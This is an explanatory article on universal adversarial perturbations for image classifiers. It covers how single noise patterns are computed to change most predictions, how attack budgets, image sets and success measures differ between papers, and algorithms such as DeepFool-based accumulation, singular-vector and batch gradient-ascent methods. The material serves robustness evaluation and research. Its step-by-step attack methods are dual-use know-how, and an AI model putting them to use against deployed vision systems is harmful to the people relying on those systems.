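# Universal adversarial perturbations on image classifiers: how they are made and how attacks and defences are compared

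## What a universal perturbation is

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that, when added to almost any image, changes the label an image classifier predicts for it. An attacker computes the pattern once, then adds it to images that were not used to compute it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which later papers usually cite as 2017. The idea has changed little since then. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) still describes the aim as a single noise pattern rather than a separate one for each image.

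### Classifiers, gradients and attacks on one image

An image classifier maps pixel values to a label. A 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph, a common input size for networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. The network turns these into one score per class, usually a thousand for ImageNet. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

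Most attacks rely on the gradient with respect to the image. For one output of the network, such as its score for "cat", this gradient is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per input. Each number is the rate at which the score would change if that input increased slightly and the others stayed the same. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to adjust them and reduce errors, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

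Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes can make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. A cheap way of finding such changes followed a year later, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start from the cost J, the quantity that training makes small, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. They take the gradient of J with respect to the image x, keep only the sign of each entry, and move every input by the same amount ε in that direction:

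x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Researchers often write it as a fraction of 255, because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 10/255 therefore lets each value rise or fall by up to 10 on that scale.

Taking several smaller steps of this kind works far better than taking a single one. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested both methods against ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. The single step produced wrong labels on 49.2% of the images, compared with 99.6% for ten smaller steps with the gradient recomputed at each.

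These attacks are image-specific because the gradient depends on the image, so the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each one. A universal perturbation uses the same pattern for every image. Once the pattern has been made, the attacker only has to add it to each new image, without computing a gradient or accessing the model.

### The definition

Write k(x) for the label that the classifier predicts for image x, and μ for the distribution from which the images come. In the definition of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a single vector v, with as many entries as the image has, is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

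1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε
2. P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from μ

The paper's symbol for the budget is ξ, but ε is more common in later work. The first condition keeps the pattern small. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in v, so ε limits how much each pixel value can change. With p = 2, the norm is the Euclidean length, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest barely change. The paper used a budget of 10 for p = ∞ and 2,000 for p = 2, with pixels on the 0–255 scale. Average images have norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so both budgets are about 4% of the image's norm.

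The second condition requires the prediction to change on at least a share 1 − δ of images. The share of images whose prediction changes is called the fooling rate. It doesn't depend on the true label, so an image that the classifier originally got wrong counts as a success if its predicted label changes, even to the correct one. Other measures of success give different numbers for the same perturbation.

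The definition does not fix δ either, so "universal" is a matter of degree. With the budget of 10, the paper's patterns changed 93.7% of predictions on one network, VGG-F, and 77.8% on another, VGG-19, and both are called universal. A network can also have more than one universal perturbation. Shuffling the order of the images used in the computation produced five different patterns for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. No two of them had a normalised inner product above 0.1 (identical patterns would have 1), so they point in nearly perpendicular directions.

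### A linear example

Why should so small a change do so much? Much of the answer is arithmetic, and a model simple enough to work by hand shows it. Let the classifier compute one score,

s(x) = w · x + b,

and predict class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input has 150,528 entries, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight in w has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 10/255, about 0.039.

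Adding v changes the score by w · v, whatever the image. To push the score up as far as the budget permits, give each entry of v the sign of the matching weight. Every product is then positive and the contributions add up:

150,528 × 0.001 × 10/255 ≈ 5.9

If the entries have random signs instead, each product has the same size, but about half are negative and they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is √150,528 × 0.001 × 10/255 ≈ 0.015. Both patterns change every pixel by the same amount, but the aligned pattern's effect is about 388 times as large, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

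If the score is the log-odds of class A, as in logistic regression, adding the aligned pattern to lower the score cuts an image's probability of class A from 95% to about 5%. A typical random pattern leaves it at 95%. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the aligned shift is ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any one pixel stays the same. On a 28 × 28 grey image with the same weights and budget, the shift would be only 0.03.

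The example also shows why a single perturbation could work on many images. The gradient of a linear score is w at every image, so a pattern computed for one image works equally well on any other image where the attacker wants to move the score in the same direction.

A fixed pattern that lowers every score by 5.9 moves images from A to B, but pushes images already in B further into B. On a test set split evenly between two classes, it cannot change more than half the predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real model of this kind, a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, and raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. Their attack uses the true label to choose between two patterns, one for the 3s and its negative for the 7s, and neither pattern alone could have had that effect on both digits.

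### What the example leaves out

Real networks are not linear, so their gradient differs from image to image, and a pattern aligned with the gradient at a photograph of a dog may do nothing to a photograph of a bus. Goodfellow and colleagues thought networks were close enough to linear for the linear argument to apply. They inferred in 2014 that perturbations generalise across clean images because a perturbation's direction matters more than the image's position in input space. Their paper also contains a difficulty for this view, because with more than two classes each class has its own weight vector, and usually no single perturbation aligns with all of them.

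*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise. Many networks are piecewise linear, built from a very large number of flat pieces, and the paper computes which pieces a straight line through the input space crosses. If the linear account were literally true, the line from an image to its adversarial version would stay within one piece. It crossed many, and lines in the gradient-sign direction tended to cross more than lines in random directions. This rules out strict linearity, but not the weaker claim that neighbouring pieces slope in similar directions, which is all a universal pattern would need.

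More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. For a large set of images they computed the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label switches. That change is perpendicular to the boundary, so it records which way the boundary faces near each image. In a two-class linear model all these arrows would be parallel. In CaffeNet they were not, but they were far from scattered: a subspace of few dimensions held most of them. The authors then compared three perturbations of Euclidean length 2,000:

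| Perturbation | Share of predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole image space | 10% |
| Random direction within the 100 leading directions of the boundary arrows | 38% |
| Universal perturbation from their algorithm | 85% |

The middle row comes from images that were not used to define the subspace, so the regularity reflects the network and its kind of data rather than the particular images. Knowing the subspace gets an attacker less than halfway to the 85%, and the rest depends on searching for a good direction inside it.

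A universal perturbation has to be longer than one made for a single image. The authors estimate that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image. In theory, this length equals the smallest change that would alter the label, multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs. Dividing 20,000 by that square root gives a smallest image-specific change of roughly 50. The universal perturbation has a length of 2,000, which is about forty times what a single image requires and a tenth of what random noise needs.

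With a thousand classes, the perturbation is much less one-sided than in the linear example, because a pattern that pushes every image towards one label fails only on the images that already have that label. Something similar happens in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) mapped how a perturbation changed GoogLeNet's labels and found that most images moved to a handful of "dominant" labels, although the algorithm doesn't target any particular label. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the image space. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) give a different interpretation, drawn from their earlier work, that the pattern carries the features of a class and the image behaves like noise added to it. They also warn that the usual explanations of image-specific attacks don't easily extend to universal ones. The two interpretations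 are compatible, but neither is a full theory.

### Surrogate and victim, untargeted and targeted

The attacker computes the pattern using the gradients or internal features of a model called the surrogate. The finished pattern has to work on the victim, which may be the same model or a different one. Many papers call the victim the "target model", but this term is unrelated to targeted attacks, which are explained below.

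In a white-box test, the surrogate and the victim are the same model. Few real attackers have that much access, but such tests are run to see how a system holds up against the worst case, according to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025). In a transfer test, the victim is a model that the attacker did not use to compute the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a strict version in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates but cannot access the victim's parameters or gradients, or query the victim while computing the attack.

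The two tests can rank attacks in opposite orders. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, going from one gradient step to ten made the attack twice as effective on ResNet-50, the surrogate model used to compute it. On VGG-16, which the attack had not used, the same change cut the error rate from 54.6% to 36.5%. Universal perturbations are also less effective on models they were not computed on, and the size of the drop varies. The one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed 77.8% of predictions on that model and 53.6% on GoogLeNet. Their GoogLeNet perturbation changed 78.9% of predictions on GoogLeNet and 39.8% on VGG-19.

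NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. An attacker who has the model but not its data counts as gray-box. Researchers who study universal perturbations use "white-box" more loosely. Zhang and colleagues list attacks that don't use the victim model's training data among their white-box results, because the attacker still has the model's weights.

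An untargeted attack succeeds when the label changes to any other class. A targeted attack succeeds only when the label changes to one class chosen in advance, so a targeted universal perturbation has to push nearly every image into the same class. Zhang and colleagues show such perturbations for the class "sea lion", and a person can make out something like a sea lion in them. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer to another model. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) notes this for image-specific attacks, where untargeted examples often transfer and targeted ones tend to do so less.

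### Why universality matters to an evaluator

Universal perturbations save computation when a classifier is tested on many images. Attacking 50,000 images with a ten-step image-specific method takes 500,000 gradient computations, and another 50,000 images take as many again. A universal pattern is computed once, which may take a long time, and then added to each image. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, count this among its main practical attractions. The evaluator can also save the pattern as a file, test later models with it, or send it to another laboratory to check the result.

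A pattern that fools a classifier on most images is also a successful image-specific perturbation for each image it fools, within the same size limit. A high fooling rate therefore shows that the classifier is vulnerable to both kinds of attack, but a low rate is little evidence that it resists image-specific attacks, which have far more freedom because they can use a different perturbation for each image.

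A universal perturbation must also work on images that were not used to compute it, because the definition takes the probability over the whole distribution μ. An image-specific attack has no such requirement, since it computes its perturbation on the image it will change. A universal perturbation can overfit the images used to compute it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their patterns on 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. The fooling rate was only slightly lower on the validation images, falling from 80.8% to 78.9% for GoogLeNet and from 85.4% to 84.0% for ResNet-152. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the GoogLeNet pattern still changed more than 30% of the validation predictions, though this was far below the 78.9% achieved with 10,000. An evaluator has to keep the two sets separate, because a fooling rate measured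 on the images used to compute a pattern can't show how well it works on new ones.

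## Fixing the rules: budget, images and measure of success

Two attacks can be meaningfully compared only if they are tested with the same budget, the same images and the same measure of success. Published papers differ on all three, and these differences can affect the results more than the choice of attack. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight white-box attacks on five ImageNet networks. The best attack changed 95.92% of predictions on average and the runner-up 94.98%, a gap of less than one percentage point. Using a different formula for success can change a weak attack's score by more than twenty percentage points.

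### The budget

Nearly all universal attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) list 17 attacks in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. Sixteen have a version with this limit, and only five have a version that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length.

The two limits allow different patterns. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a pattern that changes every value by exactly 10 has a Euclidean length of 10 × √150,528 ≈ 3,880, nearly twice the Euclidean limit of 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. But a pattern of length 2,000 could change 61 values, or about twenty pixels, from 0 to 255 if it left the rest of the image unchanged.

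Changing the norm can also change which of two networks looks weaker. With a maximum change of 10, perturbations from the same paper altered 93.3% of CaffeNet's predictions and 78.3% of VGG-16's. With a Euclidean budget of 2,000, they altered 85.6% of CaffeNet's and 90.3% of VGG-16's.

The usual maximum-change budget for universal attacks on ImageNet classifiers is still 10/255. Work on CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions, tends to use 12/255, as Huang, Erfani and colleagues do in *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025). The benchmark of image-specific transfer attacks by Wang and colleagues allows 16/255. These differences matter because the shift in a linear classifier's score is proportional to the budget. The aligned pattern that moved the score by 5.9 at 10/255 would move it by 9.4 at 16/255.

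The figure of 10 comes from a comparison with the average norm of an image, not from an experiment with human viewers. *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that take several images at once, justifies its budget of 12/255 more practically, by reporting that a larger budget made the pattern easier to see and added little to its success. The paper also reports LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, on which lower scores mean a less visible change. Its pattern scores 0.021, against 0.068 for the best-performing rival. LPIPS is useful alongside the budget, which limits only the size of the change.

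Some papers change the budget from one dataset to the next. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) use one pattern per class rather than one for all images. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they allowed a change of 0.3 of the full range, or 76.5/255. They allowed 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 10/255 on ImageNet, so the MNIST budget was more than seven times the ImageNet one. Their fooling rates of 87.49% on MNIST and 46.00% on VGG-16 are therefore weak evidence of which is easier to attack.

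An attacker can also easily apply the wrong budget by accident. For many ready-made networks, the user must scale pixel values to 0–1, subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, a student replication of the original experiment, Waris Radji followed instructions that set this deviation at 0.229 for red. If the attacker applies a limit of 10/255 after this step, the red values in the original picture can change by only 2.3/255.

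### Why patches need a separate table

A patch is a visible square or sticker that may change the pixels under it without limit but leaves the rest of the image untouched. A 50 × 50 pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image covers 5% of the picture. It can change pixel values by up to 255, compared with the usual limit of 10, and its Euclidean length can reach about 22,000, eleven times the usual limit. A pattern that changes every pixel by 10 would break any limit on area, because it covers the whole image.

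A larger budget would not make the two attacks comparable either. A maximum change of 255 would allow the patch, but it would also let an ordinary perturbation replace the whole photograph. A patch also has to work in plain sight, while a faint pattern is supposed to go unnoticed.

Researchers who study both whole-image perturbations and patches evaluate them separately. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) limits its whole-image perturbations to the usual 10 and 2,000, and compares its patches with an earlier attack, AdvCLIP, in separate tests with all other settings unchanged. Huang and colleagues also report their patch and Euclidean versions outside their main results. A fair ranking of patches would need a fixed area and position, and a rule on whether patches may cover the object the network has to recognise.

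### The images

Most later work on universal attacks keeps the ImageNet split of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with 10,000 training and 50,000 validation images, and takes 10 training images from each class. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) uses the same 10,000 to match the training set size of competing methods, since more images generally give a stronger pattern. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also test separately with only 500 training images, to represent attackers who have little data.

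Choosing when to stop may need a third set of images. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) can compute a pattern without any ImageNet photographs, but it checks progress on 1,000 pictures from Pascal VOC, another photo collection, and keeps the pattern that does best on them. If it had used the validation images for this, the final score would have been too high.

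Image-specific transfer attacks are usually tested on a much smaller set, the 1,000-image "ImageNet-compatible" set. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google Brain collected the images for a 2017 contest. It used images that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that entrants were unlikely to have tuned their methods to them. A pretrained ImageNet classifier labelled the images and people checked the labels. Entrants got 1,000 images to develop their methods on, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring.

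The labelling method probably makes the set easier than the validation images. A label passed the check only if at least one classifier had got the image right, and similar networks are likely to get it right too. The thousand public images are also no longer new to researchers.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) selects its 1,000 ImageNet images in yet another way. It takes one image per class from the validation set, choosing only images that the models in its experiments classify correctly. The set therefore depends on which models are tested. Adding a weak model excludes the images it misclassifies, which makes the remaining set easier for the other models.

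CIFAR-10 is the most common small dataset, with ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. Using it takes little compute, but it may not separate good attacks from mediocre ones. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* leaves it out because transfer attacks perform similarly on it, while some do clearly better than others on ImageNet. The paper suggests this is because ImageNet inputs have far more dimensions, which gives some attacks more room to overfit the surrogate.

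Radji's replication shows two other hazards of a small dataset. He used Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes and about 5,000 validation images. He computed his pattern from 1,000 of the validation images and then tested it on the same validation set, so about a fifth of the test images had already been used to make the pattern. VOC pictures can also contain several labelled objects, such as a person walking a dog, but he counted only one label as correct. If that label is "person", a network that predicts "dog" is counted as wrong even without an attack.

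### Resizing and clipping

A universal pattern has a fixed size, but networks take inputs of different sizes. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 pixels, while VGG-19 and ResNet-50 take 224 × 224. Wang and colleagues resize all their images from 299 to 224 before attacking them. If the tester instead adds a pattern at 299 and shrinks the result, the pattern shrinks too, and averaging neighbouring pixels weakens its fine detail. In the extreme case, a pattern that alternates between +10 and −10 averages to zero. The simplest rule is to resize the clean images first, add the pattern at the victim's own resolution and then check the budget.

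The perturbed image also has to be a valid image. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) attacks ImageNet networks with patterns borrowed from computer graphics. It first clips the pattern to the range from −ε to ε, then clips the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 255. Because of the second step, bright and dark areas receive less than the full pattern. For example, a pixel value of 250 can rise by only 5, whatever the budget.

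Saving an adversarial image as an ordinary image file rounds every value to a whole number. Kurakin and colleagues note that this rounding alone can sometimes defeat an early attack designed to find the smallest possible change. In their contest, the organisers drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 for each batch of 100 images and supplied it to the attack as an input. They then enforced the budget by bringing every submitted image back within that distance of the original.

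### Five ways to count a success

As before, k(x) is the label that the network gives image x, and v is the pattern. Let y(x) be the true label, N the number of test images and t the class that a targeted attack aims for. We write # for the number of images that meet a condition, a for the network's accuracy without the pattern, and a′ for its accuracy with the pattern.

- Fooling rate = #{k(x + v) ≠ k(x)} / N
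- Error under attack = #{k(x + v) ≠ y(x)} / N
- Success among correct = #{k(x) = y(x) and k(x + v) ≠ y(x)} / #{k(x) = y(x)}
- Relative drop in accuracy = (a − a′) / a
- Targeted success = #{y(x) ≠ t and k(x + v) = t} / #{y(x) ≠ t}

An invented example shows how much the first four measures can differ. A network classifies 760 of 1,000 images correctly. After the attacker adds the pattern, the network misclassifies 76 of those 760. Of the 240 images it got wrong from the start, 60 change label, and 12 of those become correct.

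| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | (76 + 60) / 1,000 | 13.6% |
| Error under attack | (240 − 12 + 76) / 1,000 | 30.4% |
| Success among correct | 76 / 760 | 10.0% |
| Relative drop in accuracy | (76.0 − 69.6) / 76.0 | 8.4% |

The highest score is more than three times the lowest, and any of them could appear in a paper as the "attack success rate". Wang and colleagues use that name for error under attack, and Huang and colleagues use it for relative drop. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples* calls error under attack the "universal evasion rate". Gupta and colleagues print the same 46.00% as a "fooling rate" in one table and a "success rate" in another. A reader has to find the formula to know what was measured.

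The scores differ most for weak attacks. Suppose a much stronger pattern turned 700 of the 760 correct images wrong and changed the predicted label of 220 of the other 240, making 4 of them right. The scores would be 92.0%, 93.6%, 92.1% and 91.6%, a spread of 2 points instead of 22. The choice of formula therefore matters little in most white-box tests of undefended networks, where scores are above 90%, but it matters a lot in transfer tests and tests of defences, where scores are often low.

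All four measures agree if the network classifies every test image correctly before the attack, because any change of label is then an error. Filtering out misclassified images, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation* does, makes the measures agree, but the result no longer describes the whole dataset, and the network may be more confident on the images that remain.

*Generalizable Data-free Objective* argues that the measure of success should ignore the true label, because fooling is a change in the model's output, and a poor model whose answers hardly change under attack deserves credit for its stability. The paper extends the idea to tasks without a single label per image. It takes any performance score M that ranges from 0 to R, treats the model's output on the clean image as the right answer, and defines the generalised fooling rate as (R − M) / R. For image classification with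 ordinary accuracy, this is the usual fooling rate.

The argument holds if the goal is to measure how stable a model is. But someone who relies on the classifier would not count the 12 corrected images in the example as damage. For them, success among correct is the clearest of the four measures, since it gives the share of correct answers that the attack makes wrong.

Relative drop is useful when one paper covers several tasks. Huang and colleagues apply it to classification accuracy and to CIDEr, a score for image captions that doesn't count right and wrong images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also gives its average results for universal attacks as percentage drops from clean accuracy. However, relative drop is a net figure, not the share of images fooled. It subtracts the images a perturbation corrects from those it spoils, so it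 can fall below zero. One attack in Huang and colleagues' captioning tests has a "success rate" of −0.9% because the captions scored slightly better with the perturbation than without it.

Targeted success should be measured only on images from outside the target class, as in Weng and colleagues' formula. This hardly matters with a thousand balanced classes, but it does with CIFAR-10's ten. A network with 90% accuracy whose errors spread evenly over the classes already assigns about 10% of all test images to any given class, so an attack that did nothing would score about 10%. Without the target-class images, it would score about 1%.

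### Floors and ceilings

If the pattern has no effect, error under attack equals the network's error on clean images, while the other three untargeted measures are zero. In the invented example, clean error accounts for 24.0 of the 30.4 points. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples* reports that Inception v3 misclassifies 22.3% of clean images, so an error under attack of 30% would mean that the attack had added less than 8 points.

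None of them is zero for random noise, though. *Generalizable Data-free Objective* added random patterns within a budget of 10 to the validation images and found fooling rates from 8.4% (VGG-19) to 12.9% (CaffeNet). Gupta and colleagues report 8–10% for a random perturbation. The invented attack's 13.6% would be barely better than random noise on CaffeNet.

Random noise used as a control has to be as strong as the attack, and equal budgets don't guarantee that. *Generalizable Data-free Objective* draws each value uniformly between −10 and 10, which gives a typical Euclidean length of about 2,240 on a 224 × 224 image. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples* moves every value by the full budget, up or down at random. At a budget of 10, this would give a length of 3,880, or 73% more. Optimised patterns tend to push many pixels to the limit, so the second kind of noise is the stricter control.

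With that stricter noise and a budget of 16, the median error on Inception v3 was 27.0%, and all 10,000 random patterns gave errors between 26.0% and 27.9%. Noise alone therefore lowers this network's accuracy by about 4.7 points, a relative drop of 6%. The same paper also reports an error of 46.8% for random noise, but that figure counts an image as misclassified if any of the many patterns tried on it causes an error. It therefore measures a search for each image, not a universal perturbation.

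Researchers can also use the control to find how much noise would do the same damage as a universal pattern. In Radji's replication, the universal pattern changed 40% of predictions at a Euclidean length of 2,000, while a random vector needed a length of about 10,000 to change as many. This fivefold difference doesn't depend on how many predictions noise changes at one particular budget, but it comes from a single small network.

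Chance also sets an upper limit on the relative drop in accuracy. If a fixed pattern is strong enough to hide the image, the network's answer no longer depends on what the image shows. On a balanced test set with ten classes, it will still be right about 10% of the time. If its clean accuracy was 90%, the relative drop is (90 − 10) / 90, or about 89%. If its clean accuracy was 50%, the limit is only 80%. With a thousand classes and 76% clean accuracy, it is 99.9%. An attack can exceed this limit only by making the network right less often than chance, which is easy with a separate perturbation for each image and hard with one pattern for all.

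Averaging over several datasets hides this ceiling effect. Huang and colleagues average relative drops in accuracy over eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they increased the number of models used to compute their perturbation from 16 to 64, the drop rose by 7.4 points on ImageNet but by only 1.0 on CIFAR-10, to 87.6%, which is close to the ceiling for a network with 90% clean accuracy. A dataset near its ceiling gives every strong attack a high score and leaves little room to show an improvement. Reporting scores for each dataset, along with the clean accuracy and the noise control, avoids the problem.

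Averaging over victims raises a similar problem. In the 2017 contest, the winning untargeted attack caused errors on 78.2% of images on average over all defences, and the runner-up on 77.7%. Against the defence that resisted each attack best, the winner's error rate was 13.6% and the runner-up's was 34.1%. If the organisers had ranked attacks by their worst case, the runner-up would have placed above the winner.

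## Computing the perturbation from training images

The fooling rate counts changed labels, and a very small change to the perturbation usually changes none of them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who has a surrogate's weights and a set of training images therefore can't maximise the fooling rate by gradient ascent. The methods in this section all use a substitute that is sensitive to small changes, such as the distance to a decision boundary or the loss used to train the network.

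### Adding up the smallest steps

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the distance to the boundary. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and visits the training images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the label of image xᵢ, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra change that would do so:

Δvᵢ = the shortest r for which k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ)

It then adds this step to the pattern and brings the result back within the budget:

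v ← P(v + Δvᵢ)

P is a projection, which replaces a pattern that is too large with the nearest one allowed. If the limit is on the largest change to any entry, P clips each entry to between −ε and ε. If the limit is on the Euclidean norm, P scales the whole pattern down to meet it. The algorithm makes several passes over the images and stops when the fooling rate on them reaches a chosen target.

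Nobody can compute the shortest r exactly for a deep network, so "Universal adversarial perturbations" approximates it with DeepFool, an earlier image-specific attack by some of the same researchers. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image. For each other class, it takes the gap between the current class's score and that class's score, and divides it by the length of the gap's gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. Suppose "dog" scores 2 points above "wolf", with a gradient of length 0.04, and 3 points above "bus", with a gradient of length 0.1. The estimated distances are 50 and 30, so DeepFool steps towards "bus", even though "wolf" has the higher score.

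Each step starts from xᵢ + v, the image with the current pattern added, so it only has to find the extra change needed to alter that image's label. A simpler method would be to compute a separate perturbation for every clean image and add them up. "Universal adversarial perturbations" tested this on CaffeNet, and the sum changed far fewer labels than the universal pattern of the same length.

When the algorithm updates the perturbation to fool one image, the update or the projection after it can stop the perturbation from fooling earlier images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the passes are not guaranteed to converge and that running DeepFool separately on every image is slow.

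Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, identified another problem, which is that the smallest steps for different images can partly cancel. Two steps of length 50 add up to a length of 87 if they are 60 degrees apart, but only 50 if they are 120 degrees apart. Their version therefore gives up the shortest step. Among the changes that would fool the image, it looks for the one whose direction is closest to that of the current pattern:

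Δvᵢ = the r with the largest cos(r, v) for which k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ)

Dai and Shu tested both algorithms on seven ImageNet networks with a budget of 10. They report that their algorithm reached a given fooling rate in less time and with fewer images, and that its fooling rates were 9% higher on average across white-box and transfer tests.

### Why steps for different images can work together

A universal perturbation can work at a tenth of the length that a random one needs. If the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a step computed for one image would do little to the others, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that the best universal perturbation would then have to be about as long as a random one.

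They measured the alignment on CaffeNet with the boundary arrows r(x), the smallest changes that take each image x to its boundary. They scaled every arrow to length 1 and placed the arrows side by side as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The singular values of N measure how strongly the arrows line up along each of a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction they share most. If all the arrows were parallel, only the first singular value would be above zero. The singular values fell faster for CaffeNet than for a matrix of random arrows used as a comparison, so CaffeNet's arrows lie mostly along a few directions.

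These directions span the subspace that made random perturbations more effective in the earlier comparison. They may also explain why a modest number of images is enough. If the subspace is as small as the experiment implies, the attacker needs to learn at most a few hundred directions, rather than one for each image. The paper describes the subspace as only part of the explanation and measures it on a single network.

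### Singular vectors and very small samples

If most of the useful directions are shared, a handful of images might be enough to find them. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) use a handful of images to find the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers, assuming that the disturbance will grow on its way to the output. Their method doesn't involve decision boundaries.

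Write h(x) for the values in the chosen layer and J(x) for their Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each value changes with each input. For a small pattern v,

h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x)v

The method therefore maximises the total disturbance over a batch of images,

Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖_∞ = ε

where q determines how much the largest disturbances count. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the matrix J made by stacking the Jacobians of all the images. To find it, the authors repeat one update, a version of the power method from linear algebra. With a limit on the maximum change, the update becomes

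v ← ε · sign(Jᵀψ(Jv)), with ψ(u) = sign(u)·|u|^(q−1) for each entry

Multiplying the current pattern by J gives the change it causes in the layer. The function ψ emphasises the largest entries of that change, and multiplying by Jᵀ traces them back to the pixels that cause them. Taking the sign then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. Storing J for 64 images would take an estimated 30 terabytes, but the update needs only its products with vectors, which ordinary deep learning software can compute without forming the matrix.

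With 64 images and a budget of 10, the best patterns changed 60% of VGG-19's predictions on the 50,000 validation images, 52% of VGG-16's and 44% of ResNet-50's. With 16 images, they still changed 56% of VGG-19's predictions. Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran the 2017 algorithm with 128 images, and after about ten minutes it had reached roughly 20%. They estimate it would need about 3,000 images to reach 60%. Their own method takes about a minute with 32 images.

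However, using more images hardly raises the fooling rate. On VGG-19 it levelled off at about 63%, below the 77.8% that the 2017 algorithm reached with 10,000 images. One likely reason is that the method computes its Jacobians on clean images and doesn't test the effect of adding the pattern.

Disturbing a layer more does not always change more labels. In VGG-16, the pattern for one middle layer had a singular value more than five times that of the pattern for a slightly earlier layer, but changed the predictions for slightly fewer images (50% against 52%). The pattern computed on VGG-19 changed 60% of VGG-16's predictions, more than VGG-16's own pattern. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later extended the approach to sparse patterns.

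### Gradient ascent on the average loss

Shafahi and colleagues used a more direct substitute for the fooling rate. They took the loss that developers minimise when training the network, averaged it over the images and searched for the pattern that makes it as large as possible:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

This turns the search into ordinary stochastic gradient optimisation, with the pattern in place of the weights. At each step, the attacker draws a small batch of images, adds the current pattern to all of them and computes g, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern. The usual update, which later papers call SPGD, is

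v ← clip(v + α · sign(g))

where α is the step size, often 1/255, and clip cuts each entry back to the range from −ε to ε. It is the multi-step image-specific attack with the gradient averaged over a batch. No step has to fool any particular image, and a graphics processor can handle the whole batch at once.

Shafahi and colleagues compared this method with the 2017 algorithm on the same 5,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 10 and ten passes each. They measured accuracy on the validation images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

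| | Inception v1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the 2017 algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under gradient ascent | 19.8% | 22.5% |
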